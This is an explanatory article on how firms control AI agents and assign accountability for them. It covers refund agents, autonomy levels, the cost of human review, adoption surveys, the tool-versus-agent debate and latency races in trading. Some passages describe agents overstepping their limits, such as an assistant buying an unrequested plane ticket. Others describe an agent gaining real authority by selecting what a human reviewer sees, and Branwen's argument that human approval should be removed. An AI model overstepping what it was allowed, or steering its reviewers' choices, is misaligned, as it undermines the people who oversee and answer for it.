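# Control and Accountability for Task-Specific AI Agents Deployed by Firms

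## What a task-specific agent is and who stands behind it

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by acting through tools, accounts or machinery, without a person approving every step. Firms use agents to trade securities, set prices, refuse insurance claims, screen job applicants, drive taxis, pay refunds and change live computer systems. In each case the program's output takes effect directly, for example by moving money, changing a price or turning a car.

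Most other AI software lacks that direct effect. A program that sorts photographs into categories does not usually count as an agent. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) draws this line because such a program predicts and classifies but takes no action. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent for the same reason. If a firm connects the chatbot to its payment system and lets it send money, the chatbot becomes an agent, even though the model has not changed.

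Researchers have no standard definition of "agent", a term that entered computer science in the 1970s. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI's describes a system that accomplishes tasks independently on someone's behalf. Anthropic's requires a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language) that directs its own process and use of tools. OpenAI's guide for developers, *A practical guide to building agents*, is stricter than OpenAI's general definition and includes only software in which a language model controls the sequence of steps. That would exclude most of the trading programs that banks have run for decades. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government's media and technology authority (IMDA), takes a wider view. It concentrates on language-model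 agents but recognises older ones that follow fixed rules. The wider definition works better for questions of control and responsibility, because a wrong price costs the buyer the same whichever kind of program set it.

A task-specific agent is an agent that a firm deploys for one kind of decision, such as refunds or the routing of share orders. The term describes the agent's job, not the model inside it. A refund agent may contain the same general model that writes poems and corrects computer code for other customers. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, written when GPT-4 was current, distinguishes how far a system can pursue goals without supervision from how wide a range of abilities it has. A simple trading program can only trade, but a general model in a refund agent can still respond to a request for legal advice or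 to a customer's attempt to manipulate it. The firm can keep that model to refunds only through its instructions, tools and checks.

### One refund, step by step

*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), by the UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), lists refunds among the ordinary business uses of agents. Suppose an online retailer of kitchen equipment rents a refund agent from a software company. The retailer supplies its written refund policy, lets the agent read order records, and connects it to a tool that returns money to a customer's card. The agent may issue refunds of up to $100 by itself, but an employee must approve anything larger. A customer writes that an $80 coffee grinder arrived with a cracked lid.

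The agent first observes by reading the message and the attached photograph and looking up the order, the delivery date and the policy. It does not use information that the retailer keeps elsewhere, such as a warehouse note that a whole batch was cracked.

The model then compares the facts with the policy and decides whether to ask for another photograph, refuse, pay, or pass the case to an employee. It has to interpret loose wording such as "damaged in transit". OpenAI gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent because it involves judgement and exceptions.

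To issue a refund, the model produces a structured request that contains the name of the refund tool, the order number and the amount. Ordinary software then carries out the request. The retailer can add a check to this software so that it rejects any amount above $100, regardless of what the model has produced.

Last, the system records the message, the records it consulted, the payment request, the result and the time. IMDA lists such logging as a usual component of an agent. The log does not explain why the agent acted. A language model will readily generate reasons for a decision, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cautions that those reasons sound plausible and may not be the true ones. The log of what the agent read and did is more dependable evidence.

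One refund may take several turns of this cycle, as the agent looks up the order, asks for a photograph, waits, reads the reply and pays. Developers build the cycle as a loop that ends on a set condition, such as a final reply, an error or a maximum number of turns.

### Older programs and language-model agents

An older type of pricing program goes through the same four steps. Every few minutes it reads rivals' prices, applies a rule (one cent below the cheapest rival, never below cost), changes the shop's price and logs the change. A trading program reads market data, checks whether its rule calls for an order and, if so, sends the order and records it. Both programs run without anyone approving individual prices or orders.

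Computer scientists described such software as agents long before language models existed. In 1995, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings defined an agent as a system that acts by itself, communicates with other agents, responds to its surroundings and pursues goals. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert's report of an Oxford symposium, traces today's usage to that definition. Participants at the symposium placed agents on a spectrum, with the thermostat at the simple end and large trading systems and self-driving cars much further along.

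The two generations differ in how well a firm can predict what the software will do. A program made of condition-and-action rules always gives the same output for the same input, and an engineer can work out that output by reading the rules. But Lassiter and Bent note that a purely rule-based agent can handle only situations its designers anticipated. Suppose a customer writes that the grinder works perfectly but that her blind father cannot use its touch controls, which the product page failed to mention. A rule-based refund program has no rule for this, so it rejects the claim or stops. A language-model agent can interpret the message and apply the policy's general terms to it.

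The drawback of that flexibility is that a language-model agent may treat the same request differently on two occasions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this variation by giving an agent the same task many times. If p is the share of runs in which it succeeds, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that handles the grinder request correctly in half of the runs scores 0, and one that does so in nine runs out of ten scores 0.64. An agent that gets it wrong every time scores 1, the maximum, because consistency is separate from accuracy. The distinction has some practical value, because a firm will find a fault that occurs every time much sooner than an intermittent one.

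Rabanser and colleagues reserve the word "predictability" for whether an agent's stated confidence indicates when it is likely to fail. A retailer could use a dependable confidence score to send doubtful refunds to an employee. They also draw a contrast with aviation, where the US regulator requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically, meaning identically under identical conditions. Few business agents come near that standard.

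Older programs can be unpredictable too. Some pricing and trading programs learn from data instead of following written rules. Even programs with fixed rules, each repeatable on its own, may produce a price that nobody planned when rival firms' programs react to each other's prices. Firms make language models more predictable by surrounding them with fixed rules like the $100 limit, and IMDA describes most agents in business use as hybrids of this kind.

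### Autonomy as a setting

Autonomy is how far an agent operates without a person's involvement. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that it is a design decision, separate from the agent's ability. A very capable agent can be designed to ask for approval before every step, and a limited one can run unattended on a simple job.

The firm that deploys the agent decides which actions need approval, which accounts and tools the agent can use, and how long it may run before it stops or reports. Using the same model, the retailer could let the agent draft refunds for an employee to send, let it pay small sums, as in the example, or let it pay everything and have someone read a report the next day.

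Feng and colleagues describe the range by the person's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Two common phrases cover the part of the range that matters most to firms. A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the agent act and can intervene. The refund agent has a human in the loop above $100 and, if somebody is actually watching, a human on the loop below it.

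Some writers define autonomy separately from the agent's reach, which Feng and colleagues call "agency". In their example, an agent that has access only to a calculator but works all day without supervision has small reach and high autonomy. IMDA makes a similar distinction. It is useful because a deployer has to decide both what needs approval and what the agent can access. Requiring approval gives a person the chance to catch a particular mistake, while restricting the agent's accounts caps the damage from mistakes that nobody catches.

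The deployer lets the agent choose how to reach a goal. Reed and colleagues separate goal autonomy, which stays with people, from solution autonomy, which the agent receives. In a driverless taxi, the passenger names the destination and the car chooses the lane. Likewise, the retailer sets the goal of settling refund requests under its policy, but the agent chooses which records to consult and in what order. Those choices can lead to unexpected behaviour.

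Firms do give agents less authority than their technical ability would allow. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two such systems at ExxonMobil. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could do the whole job alone, but a person approves consequential repairs because a bad one can corrupt other data further along. The other answers engineers' questions about oil wells, and the company limits it to advice because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. The paper compares this arrangement to an employee who is fully able to do a task but still needs a signature. ExxonMobil's own staff wrote the paper and chose both cases to illustrate their framework, so the cases show that a firm can separate capability from permission in practice, but not whether doing so reduces errors.

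The company that builds the agent limits the deployer's choices by determining which settings exist. Data-protection rules, the EU's AI Act and internal security policies can also restrict the agent's access to data or reserve certain decisions for people, a point that *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes about regulated industries.

### The parties and what each can know

Six parties stand around the refund agent.

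| Party | In the example | What it can know | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that trained the language model | The model's general weaknesses, from testing | The model and the terms of its use |
| Agent vendor | The software company that built the refund agent and rents it out | How model, instructions and tools fit together; faults that other clients report | The agent's design, its default settings and the controls on offer |
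| Deployer | The retailer | Its own policy, records and customers, and what an error costs | Access, spending limit, approvals, and whether the agent runs at all |
| Reviewer | The employee who approves large refunds and checks a sample of small ones | The case as the screen presents it | The single decision, if the retailer has granted that authority |
| User | The customer who writes in | The facts of the purchase | The information in the request |
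| Affected person | Anyone who gains or loses by the outcome, including people who never contacted the agent | Often only the result | Very little, short of a complaint or a legal claim |

One company can hold several of these roles. A retailer that builds its own agent, for example, is both vendor and deployer. The user may be an employee, such as an engineer who asks an agent to restart a server. The labels also vary across the literature. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the company that adapts the model and "user" for the firm that then uses it, but in the EU's AI Act "deployer" means that second firm.

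No single party understands the whole system. The model provider knows how the model tends to fail but not how a retailer will use it, while the retailer knows how it will use the model but not how the model tends to fail. Reed and colleagues give several reasons why such knowledge doesn't reach the other companies in the chain. Companies keep some of it confidential, and sometimes the company that created a risk is unaware of it. Other risks arise only when separately built parts are combined, so nobody could have found them by examining one part.

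In a chain this long, each party can easily blame the next. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an AI assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model provider could have trained a more reliable model, the company that built the assistant could have required approval for purchases, the user could have not given the assistant authority to make purchases, and the airline could have required a person's confirmation. They propose that at least one person or company should be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated. This assumes that a suitable party exists, which people who believe in a "responsibility gap" deny.

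### One refund gone wrong

Suppose the retailer has two customers with the same name who have both bought the grinder. The agent searches by name, opens the wrong order and sends $80 to the second customer's card. It tells the first customer that her money is on its way. The refund is below $100, so it goes through without an employee's approval.

Control is the power to limit, correct or stop what an agent does. The retailer exercised control in advance by setting the $100 limit, and it can still suspend the agent and try to recall the payment. The agent vendor has a different kind of control, because it can redesign the search so that the agent must match an order number.

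Human oversight is the part of control that people exercise by watching, approving, correcting or reversing an agent's decisions. The spending limit is control without oversight because it works with nobody present. An employee who checks a sample of refunds the next morning provides oversight of this refund only if the sample includes it, the screen shows enough to reveal the mismatch, and the employee has the authority to reverse the payment.

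Accountability is the duty of an identified person or firm to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Here the retailer is accountable, and within the retailer, the manager responsible for refunds. That manager owes the first customer an explanation of why her money went to someone else. The manager also owes one to the second customer, who never dealt with the agent and may see $80 appear on her card and then disappear. The duty remains even if the employee catches the mistake and nobody loses money.

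Liability is the narrower legal obligation to compensate for harm or pay a penalty. If the first customer had a right to the refund, the retailer still owes her $80. Whether the retailer can recover the money from the agent vendor depends on the contract between them. According to *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, a business is responsible under UK consumer law for an agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent.

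These four do not always fall to the same party. The vendor controls the faulty search but may owe the customer nothing, while the retailer owes her money because of a design it cannot change. Reed and colleagues cite an argument by the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor that accountability makes sense only where one party has both the knowledge and the ability to control. On a strict reading, neither company qualifies, since the vendor did not know about the duplicate names and the retailer did not know how the search worked. But the retailer could have asked the vendor how the agent identifies an order, tested the agent on its own records, or refused to connect the payment tool until it had an answer. IMDA expects deployers to take such steps. In its view, they remain accountable and should narrow an agent's use where a supplier discloses too little. The retailer could also have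 had an employee approve every refund, but it did not because the employee's time costs money.

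## Why firms let agents act without prior approval

Whether an employee's approval is worth its cost depends on four quantities: the share of decisions the agent gets wrong (q), the average loss from a wrong decision (L), the share of errors a reviewer catches (s), and the cost of one review, including the delay (c).

If the agent acts alone, the firm can expect to lose q × L per decision. With a reviewer, the firm pays c on every decision and still loses q × (1 − s) × L through the errors that the reviewer misses. Acting alone is cheaper when

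q × L < c + q × (1 − s) × L,

which simplifies to

c > s × q × L.

Review prevents an average loss of s × q × L per decision. If a review costs more than that, the firm saves money by letting the agent act without one.

Suppose the refund agent gets 2% of cases wrong, a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and a review costs $1. If a typical error costs $40, review prevents 0.6 × 0.02 × $40 = $0.48 of loss per decision, which is less than it costs, so the firm lets the agent act alone. If an error costs $5,000, review prevents $60 of loss and is worth doing. Review breaks even when an error costs about $83, which is why a firm might choose a spending limit of around $100 instead of reviewing everything or nothing.

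The break-even point rises to about $333 if a better model gets only 0.5% of cases wrong, so firms have a reason to extend an agent's authority as it improves. It also rises when reviewers are more expensive. If a specialist spends $50 worth of time on each case, and the agent still gets 2% of cases wrong, review pays only when an error costs more than about $4,200.

The rule treats errors as separate events, but an agent that misreads a new refund policy may repeat the same mistake thousands of times overnight. An employee who notices the third such case can stop the rest, so review is worth more than the rule indicates. But reviewers sometimes overturn correct decisions, which adds a cost that the rule omits, and the catch rate s can fall as they grow used to approving.

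### When other people bear the loss

A firm that applies the rule will count only the losses it bears itself. Suppose an error does $5,000 of damage but the firm pays for only 1% of it, or $50, because most of the people affected never complain or cannot prove what happened. Review then saves the firm 0.6 × 0.02 × $50 = $0.60 per decision, which is less than the $1 it costs, so the firm drops it. Review would have prevented $60 of damage per decision on average, so dropping it leaves the firm and the people affected $59 worse off overall.

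Liability law can change this result by moving the loss back to the firm. In the example, review becomes worthwhile once the firm bears a little over $83 of the $5,000 in damage, or about 1.7%. But when an error does only $100 of damage, the firm must bear more than 83% of it before a $1 review is worthwhile. Partial liability can therefore make firms check decisions that could do great harm, while having little effect on decisions that could do only minor harm.

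It also matters who loses money from an error. The retailer does if the agent wrongly pays a refund, but if the agent wrongly refuses one, the customer does, and the retailer keeps the money at least until the customer complains or shops elsewhere. The retailer's $100 limit reflects this difference, since it sends larger refunds to an employee for a decision but lets the agent refuse any claim by itself.

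### What developers reported in 2025

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, collected evidence on how firms make these choices. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams that had built agents on language models and surveyed 306 practitioners. Their main results come from the interviews and from 86 survey responses about systems in regular use or in a pilot.

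Most of the developers wanted to save time. Of those who gave reasons for building an agent, 80% named higher productivity and 72% named fewer hours of human work, while only 12% named lower risk. Time saved is also the easiest benefit to measure, because a team can compare how long a job takes with and without the agent. The harm from errors often appears much later. One team's agent prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment, and the team learns of mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients. Such a firm can calculate c from its payroll but has to guess q × L, so it can easily undervalue review.

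Most of the agents had little freedom. In the survey, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers set the sequence of tasks in advance. The insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity, and then identifies risks. It completes each task itself but cannot change the order or the goal. But the number of steps is an imperfect measure of control, because a refund agent can find an order and send the money in fewer than ten steps.

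Many teams reduced L instead of requiring approval. One agent investigates software failures and writes reports for engineers but cannot change the live system. Other teams let agents make changes only in an isolated copy, where fixed rules check the changes before they go live. About half of the surveyed agents served the firm's own employees, and interviewees said they started with internal users because errors there do less harm and colleagues are available to spot them.

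Two teams also cut the cost of review by having a second model score each output and sending an expert only the low-scoring ones and a random sample of the rest. If the doubtful tenth of refund cases contains half of all the errors, the error rate among those cases is 10%, compared with 2% overall. By the delegation rule, reviewing them prevents 0.6 × 0.10 × $40 = $2.40 of loss per case, so a $1 review is worthwhile even for small refunds. The saving depends on the scores reliably identifying the bad cases.

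Firms seldom left people out for the sake of speed. Of the surveyed agents, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond, and 17% had no set time limit. Only 5 of the 20 case studies involved agents that had to respond in real time, including two voice agents that had to keep pace with human conversation. Interviewees said that agents taking minutes were still about ten times as fast as the people who had done the work before. For such jobs, unlike those in markets where milliseconds matter, c consists mainly of the reviewer's wages, though waiting until the next morning for approval can still cancel the gain.

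These percentages describe a select group. The researchers began with teams in their own professional networks and found others from there, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They looked for successful deployments, so the study offers little evidence about agents that firms abandoned. Respondents could skip questions, and only 60 answered the one about steps. Even in a random sample of that size, the 68% figure would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Pan and colleagues advise against reading their results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Newer models have also since replaced the ones these teams used.

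The study also suggests that firms may not know their agents' error rates. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no standard set of test cases with known answers, and only 39% of survey respondents had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the same job. Without such tests, a firm cannot estimate q reliably. It may choose a limit of ten steps or $100 because that feels safe, then adjust it after something goes wrong.

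### Adoption, savings and reversals in 2026

Use of agents has grown since then, mainly in large companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports on an annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said they were expanding their use of agents beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. The share stayed at 22% for smaller organisations. The rule may partly explain the gap. Testing an agent and connecting it to a firm's records costs roughly the same whether it handles a thousand cases or a million, so a large firm can spread that cost over more decisions.

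Adopting agents and letting them act without approval are separate decisions, and the evidence on the second is less consistent. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat of firms that deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of respondents said their firm let some changes to live computer systems go ahead on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year. In August the figure was 56%. Such a large drop in one month may reflect differences in who answered as much as changes in firms' views. *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* (Sostav, 2026), a Russian trade-press report, found that 10% of companies let agents make decisions without a person. The two results are hard to compare because VentureBeat also counted firms that only planned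 to drop approval and firms that dropped it only for certain changes.

Firms deploy agents for two economic reasons, according to research by John Horton and Peyman Shahidi summarised in Stackpole's *Agentic AI, explained* (MIT Sloan School of Management). An agent may make better decisions than a person, or it may make similar or somewhat worse decisions at a fraction of the cost. A firm that deploys agents for the second reason can knowingly accept more errors than its staff used to make. That may be reasonable if the errors cost little and the firm pays for them, but it is worse for customers if they bear the losses.

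The reported savings are large, but firms and vendors have good reason to present them favourably. AIUseCaseHub's *The state of enterprise AI* (2026), a catalogue of 3,980 published deployments of all kinds of AI, finds a median time reduction of 50% across the 294 cases that give a figure. According to the catalogue, vendors supply such figures and nobody audits them. Almost 70% of its percentage claims are multiples of five, which suggests estimates more than measurements. Freeing 20% of someone's time also does not cut labour costs by 20%, as Kate Kellogg, a management professor at MIT quoted by Stackpole, points out. Kellogg and colleagues studied an agent that searches clinical notes for harmful reactions in cancer patients, and found that 80% of the work went into preparing data, winning agreement, governance and fitting the agent into existing routines.

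Klarna, a Swedish payments company, shows how good average results can mislead. In early 2024, according to *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Klarna reported that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, about two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and had done the work of 700 full-time staff. The company expected the assistant to add $40 million to that year's profit. In 2025 it began recruiting human representatives again. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports that Klarna's chief executive admitted the company had gone too far in using the chatbot to cut costs. An assistant can handle most conversations cheaply and still fail in those where a failure loses the company a customer.

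Commonwealth Bank of Australia expected its AI phone service to reduce calls to staff, but calls rose and the bank withdrew a plan to cut 45 jobs. Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control fell short. A Ford executive said the company had wrongly expected that giving AI its design requirements would lead to good products (Illingworth, 2026, *The Work AI Handed Back*). Ford still uses the tools and credits both them and the engineers for better quality. The Ford case is weaker evidence about agents because a quality-control tool may only flag defects for someone else to act on. But both companies found that staff had been doing more than the task the software took over.

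Surveys suggest that such reversals are common, but not how common. Huxiu reports on a survey by Careerminds, a company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, of 600 human-resources staff who had been involved in layoffs. Of these, 54.6% said that AI-related cuts had not been worth it because the technology needed more human supervision than expected, and only 8.4% said that the results had fully met expectations. More than half of the firms started rehiring within six months. However, Careerminds earns money from layoffs and rehiring, and it asked about AI in general rather than agents specifically. Bussewitz notes that firms often keep quiet about reversals, so public cases probably understate the total.

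The complaint about supervision fits the delegation rule closely. A firm that expects q to be low will plan to do without reviewers and count their wages as a saving. If q turns out higher, review becomes worthwhile again, and the firm must pay for both the agent and the people who check it.

### Who should have the final say

The delegation rule assumes a reviewer's catch rate is fixed, but people put in more effort when their work matters more. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) presents an economic model of this effect, in which a firm must choose a project without knowing which one is best. An AI identifies the firm's best project with probability E and otherwise finds nothing. An employee works out what the projects are worth with probability e, and a higher e takes more effort.

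The employee and the firm want somewhat different things. If the firm's best project is worth 1 to the firm, the employee's favourite is worth α to it, a number between 0 and 1. In the same way, the firm's best project gives the employee only a fraction β of what the employee's own favourite would. Whoever has the final say uses the other's recommendation as a fallback, and if both find nothing, the firm gets 0. The firm's expected result is therefore

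- E + (1 − E) × e × α if the AI has the final say, and
- e × α + (1 − e) × E if the employee has it.

When the AI has authority, the employee's work affects the outcome only if the AI finds nothing, so the employee puts in less effort. The paper calls this falling "asleep at the wheel". In the simplest version of its model, effort is 1 − E when the AI decides and 1 − Eβ when the employee decides. The results below use α = 0.9 and β = 0.5.

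| Reliability of the AI (E) | Employee's effort if the AI decides | Firm's result if the AI decides | Employee's effort if the employee decides | Firm's result if the employee decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The firm does better to let the employee decide when it has the weaker AI, and slightly better to let the AI decide when it has the stronger one. The weaker AI leaves the firm worse off than having no AI, because the employee relies on it and puts less effort into finding the answer. This simple version exaggerates the loss, since it assumes that an employee without an AI always finds the answer. Under less extreme assumptions, an AI can still leave the firm worse off if the employee's effort falls steeply enough as the AI improves.

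Athey and colleagues derive four kinds of AI from the model. "Replacement AI" is good enough to make the decision, and "augmentation AI" helps a person who keeps the final say. In both cases the firm wants the best system it can get. But where employees' effort is very sensitive to incentives, the firm may prefer an "unreliable AI", which decides but fails often enough to keep people working, or an "antagonistic AI", whose recommendations employees dislike so much that they search for something better. These last two show how far the incentive problem could go in theory. No firm in the paper has tried either, and the paper has no data on how strongly real employees respond.

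The model also assumes that an AI that finds the firm's best project will choose it. That is a strong assumption for language-model agents. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare giving an agent a goal to writing a contract, because nobody can list every situation in advance and the agent may fill the gaps in ways the firm did not intend. A formal analysis, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), finds that to be willing to delegate every possible decision, a principal would need total trust in the agent's beliefs if the agent shares its values, and near-perfect alignment if it does not. A retailer that delegates only refunds needs to know only that the agent handles refunds well enough, which it can test.

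A person can have the final say without being in control. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI and argues that a system can gain real authority by choosing which options a manager sees, even if the manager approves the result. The refund agent could gain real authority by accident. If it opens the wrong customer's order for an $800 refund and presents a tidy summary, the employee who approves the payment has only formal authority over the decision.

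### Tools that advise and agents that act

Writers on AI safety argued about whether AI should advise or act long before firms connected language models to payment systems. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, then known for evaluating charities, proposed that advanced AI should work as a "tool", like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. Any program that calculates a best action can either show it to a person or carry it out. Karnofsky thought a very capable AI that only showed its results would be far safer and still extremely useful.

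The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would outcompete tools. One reason is that human approval limits speed. If a person's approval takes half the time of each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed, and the better the software becomes, the more the firm gains by removing the person. Branwen also argues that people want results more than advice. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive, so a perfect driverless car serves them better than a perfect map.

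Human checking may also lose its value as software improves. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team. Strong players once contributed much by choosing among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, in Branwen's account, the human partner more often caused defeats, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. But chess favours this argument because its rules never change and every game ends in a clear result. A refund agent has to handle new products, policies and frauds, and may never get feedback on its mistakes.

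Branwen also argues that an AI that can choose its own data and experiments will become more intelligent than one that only answers questions, and so will give better advice too. The history of language models only partly supports this. Hadfield and Koh explain that developers first train these models to predict the next word of a text, and only then refine them with methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Much of the ability of today's agents came from the first stage, a kind of training that Branwen expected to be inferior.

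In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that economic pressure need not lead to general AI agents that pursue broad goals and improve themselves. In Drexler's account, customers pay for services such as translation, driving or design, and a separate system can supply each one. Developers can test those systems individually and use one to check another. Drexler expects some services to be agents, but argues that no customer needs a single agent that does everything and sets its own direction.

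Drexler accepts that firms will let AI act where it beats people on speed and quality, as in missile guidance and financial trading. He expects high-level strategy to stay with people, because strategic choices leave time to think, mistakes do serious damage, and an AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer people several excellent options. This last reason is weaker if we distinguish formal from real authority, since people may make the final choice while whoever selects the options controls much of it. Branwen similarly worries that a summary may leave out the one drawback a person would care about. Small decisions can also add up to strategy. A retailer's managers may write its refund policy, but an agent that interprets "damaged in transit" ten thousand times a month largely determines what the policy means.

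Economic theory gives Branwen some support. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models an economy in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and more knowledgeable people help them with hard cases. Total output is higher when AI can do the work itself than when it can only advise. AI that acts mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, who can use it for routine work, while AI that only advises mainly benefits the least knowledgeable, who get help without a new competitor. In the model, an unsolved problem produces nothing, but a real agent can also do damage, such as paying the wrong customer or deleting a database. Counting that damage would shrink the advantage of letting AI act.

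Both writers have turned out to be partly right. Firms, especially large ones, increasingly use AI that acts, as Branwen predicted. But the deployed agents mostly resemble Drexler's services, with one job, a planned sequence of tasks and a person close by. Neither writer fully anticipated how these agents would be built. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 14 used general models without retraining them for the job, so a typical agent stays narrow only because of its instructions and permissions, which the firm can quickly loosen. Branwen allows that law, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow the move from advice to action, but expects the pressure on firms to remain. That pressure is strongest in the trading that both writers cite, where a firm that waits for a person to approve each order may lose the trade to a faster rival.

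## How speed becomes a basis of competition

A firm gains from being first only if a rival could otherwise take the same opportunity. No rival can pay a retailer's refunds, so a refund agent that answers in a millisecond earns the retailer no more than one that takes a minute. Delay matters little for most business agents for the same reason. Speed matters in buying an underpriced share because many firms can see it, only one can buy it, and the exchange fills whichever order arrives first.

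In such a market, a tiny speed advantage can win a firm the entire profit. If five equally fast firms compete for a $30 profit, each earns $6 on average. If one of them becomes a millionth of a second faster than the rest, it takes the $30 every time. Firms therefore spend heavily to reduce latency, the time between an event and the agent's response to it.

### One race between two exchanges

A market maker is a firm that continuously offers both to buy and to sell a share, and earns the difference between the two prices, called the spread. Suppose a market maker offers to sell 1,000 shares at $20.00 on each of two exchanges, A and B. A large buyer on A buys every share on offer there, and traders on A are now willing to pay $20.03. The market maker's offer on B is still $20.00, and traders call such an outdated offer a stale quote.

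According to Judge Rosenbaum (2026), in *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, information takes between 185 and 341 microseconds (millionths of a second) to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey. When news of the change arrives, several firms' agents send B an order to buy at $20.00, usually with an instruction to cancel if it cannot go through at once. The market maker's agent sends a request to withdraw the offer.

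B's computer handles these messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buyer's order arrives first, that buyer gets 1,000 shares at $20.00, sells them on A at $20.03 and makes $30 at the market maker's expense. If the withdrawal arrives first, nobody gets the shares. Everyone who was too late gets a failure notice.

Economists call this latency arbitrage, and it requires no secret information. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim showed in 2015 that the profit would exist even if every firm learned the news at the same instant and used the same equipment, because the exchange would still have to process one message before the others. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) compares the contest to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off. Each firm has to buy speed to protect itself from the others, and once they have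 all bought it, none is ahead. Market makers recover their losses from the race by widening the spread, which makes trading more expensive for investors.

### What failed orders reveal

Ordinary market data record trades and changes to quotes, so they leave out the losers of a race. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses every message that traders and the London Stock Exchange sent each other about the 350 largest listed companies, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. The data cover 43 trading days between August and October 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages.

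They counted a race when at least two traders acted on the same share, at the same price, on the same side of the market and "at the same time", with at least one success and one failure. The timing condition is the hardest to define, so they required the second message to arrive too soon for its sender to have reacted to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message, and the fastest firms needed another 29 to respond to the result, so the usual window was around 180 microseconds.

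The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Some races were so close that small random delays inside the exchange decided them, and in about 4% of races the message that arrived later won. Races in a typical FTSE 100 share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day, yet they produced about 22% of its trading volume. That figure depends on how a race is defined, and it rose to 44% with a window of up to three milliseconds.

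Six firms accounted for 82% of the race wins and 87% of the losses. They lost so often because they were mostly racing each other. They also made about 80% of the trades against stale quotes but supplied only 42% of those quotes, so slower firms lost money to faster ones. Firms trying to cancel a stale quote won only about a tenth of the races.

An average race was worth about £2, and in a fifth of races the winner's position was losing money one second later. But these small sums add up, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races cost other traders about 0.5 basis points, or 50 pence for every £10,000 traded. Since the average spread was just over 3 basis points, they calculate that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%.

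Their best-known figure, $5 billion a year across the world's share markets, is less certain. They extrapolated it from nine weeks of data on one exchange, and their estimates range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. Rosenbaum also gives $5 billion but attributes it to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, where two of the three researchers worked, so it is probably the same estimate and not independent confirmation.

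Later measurements show faster trading but mostly lack the data on failed orders needed to count races. *Automated Trading System*, which uses data from 2019 to 2025, finds that the first reactions to US economic news came after 2 microseconds at CME, a futures exchange in Chicago, and after 4 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) at Eurex, a German one. Light travels just over a metre in 4 nanoseconds. Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, followed one CME futures contract for more than a year and found that the exchange often processed two transactions within a fraction of a microsecond. Races would produce this pattern, but other causes might too.

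The same pressure has appeared in cryptocurrency trading. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) examines traders who profit from price differences by making two linked trades on the exchange Binance. The typical delay between the two trades fell from 70–80 milliseconds to less than 10, and the profit on each pair declined. This was probably because more firms were competing for the same opportunities.

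### Shops that change prices at different speeds

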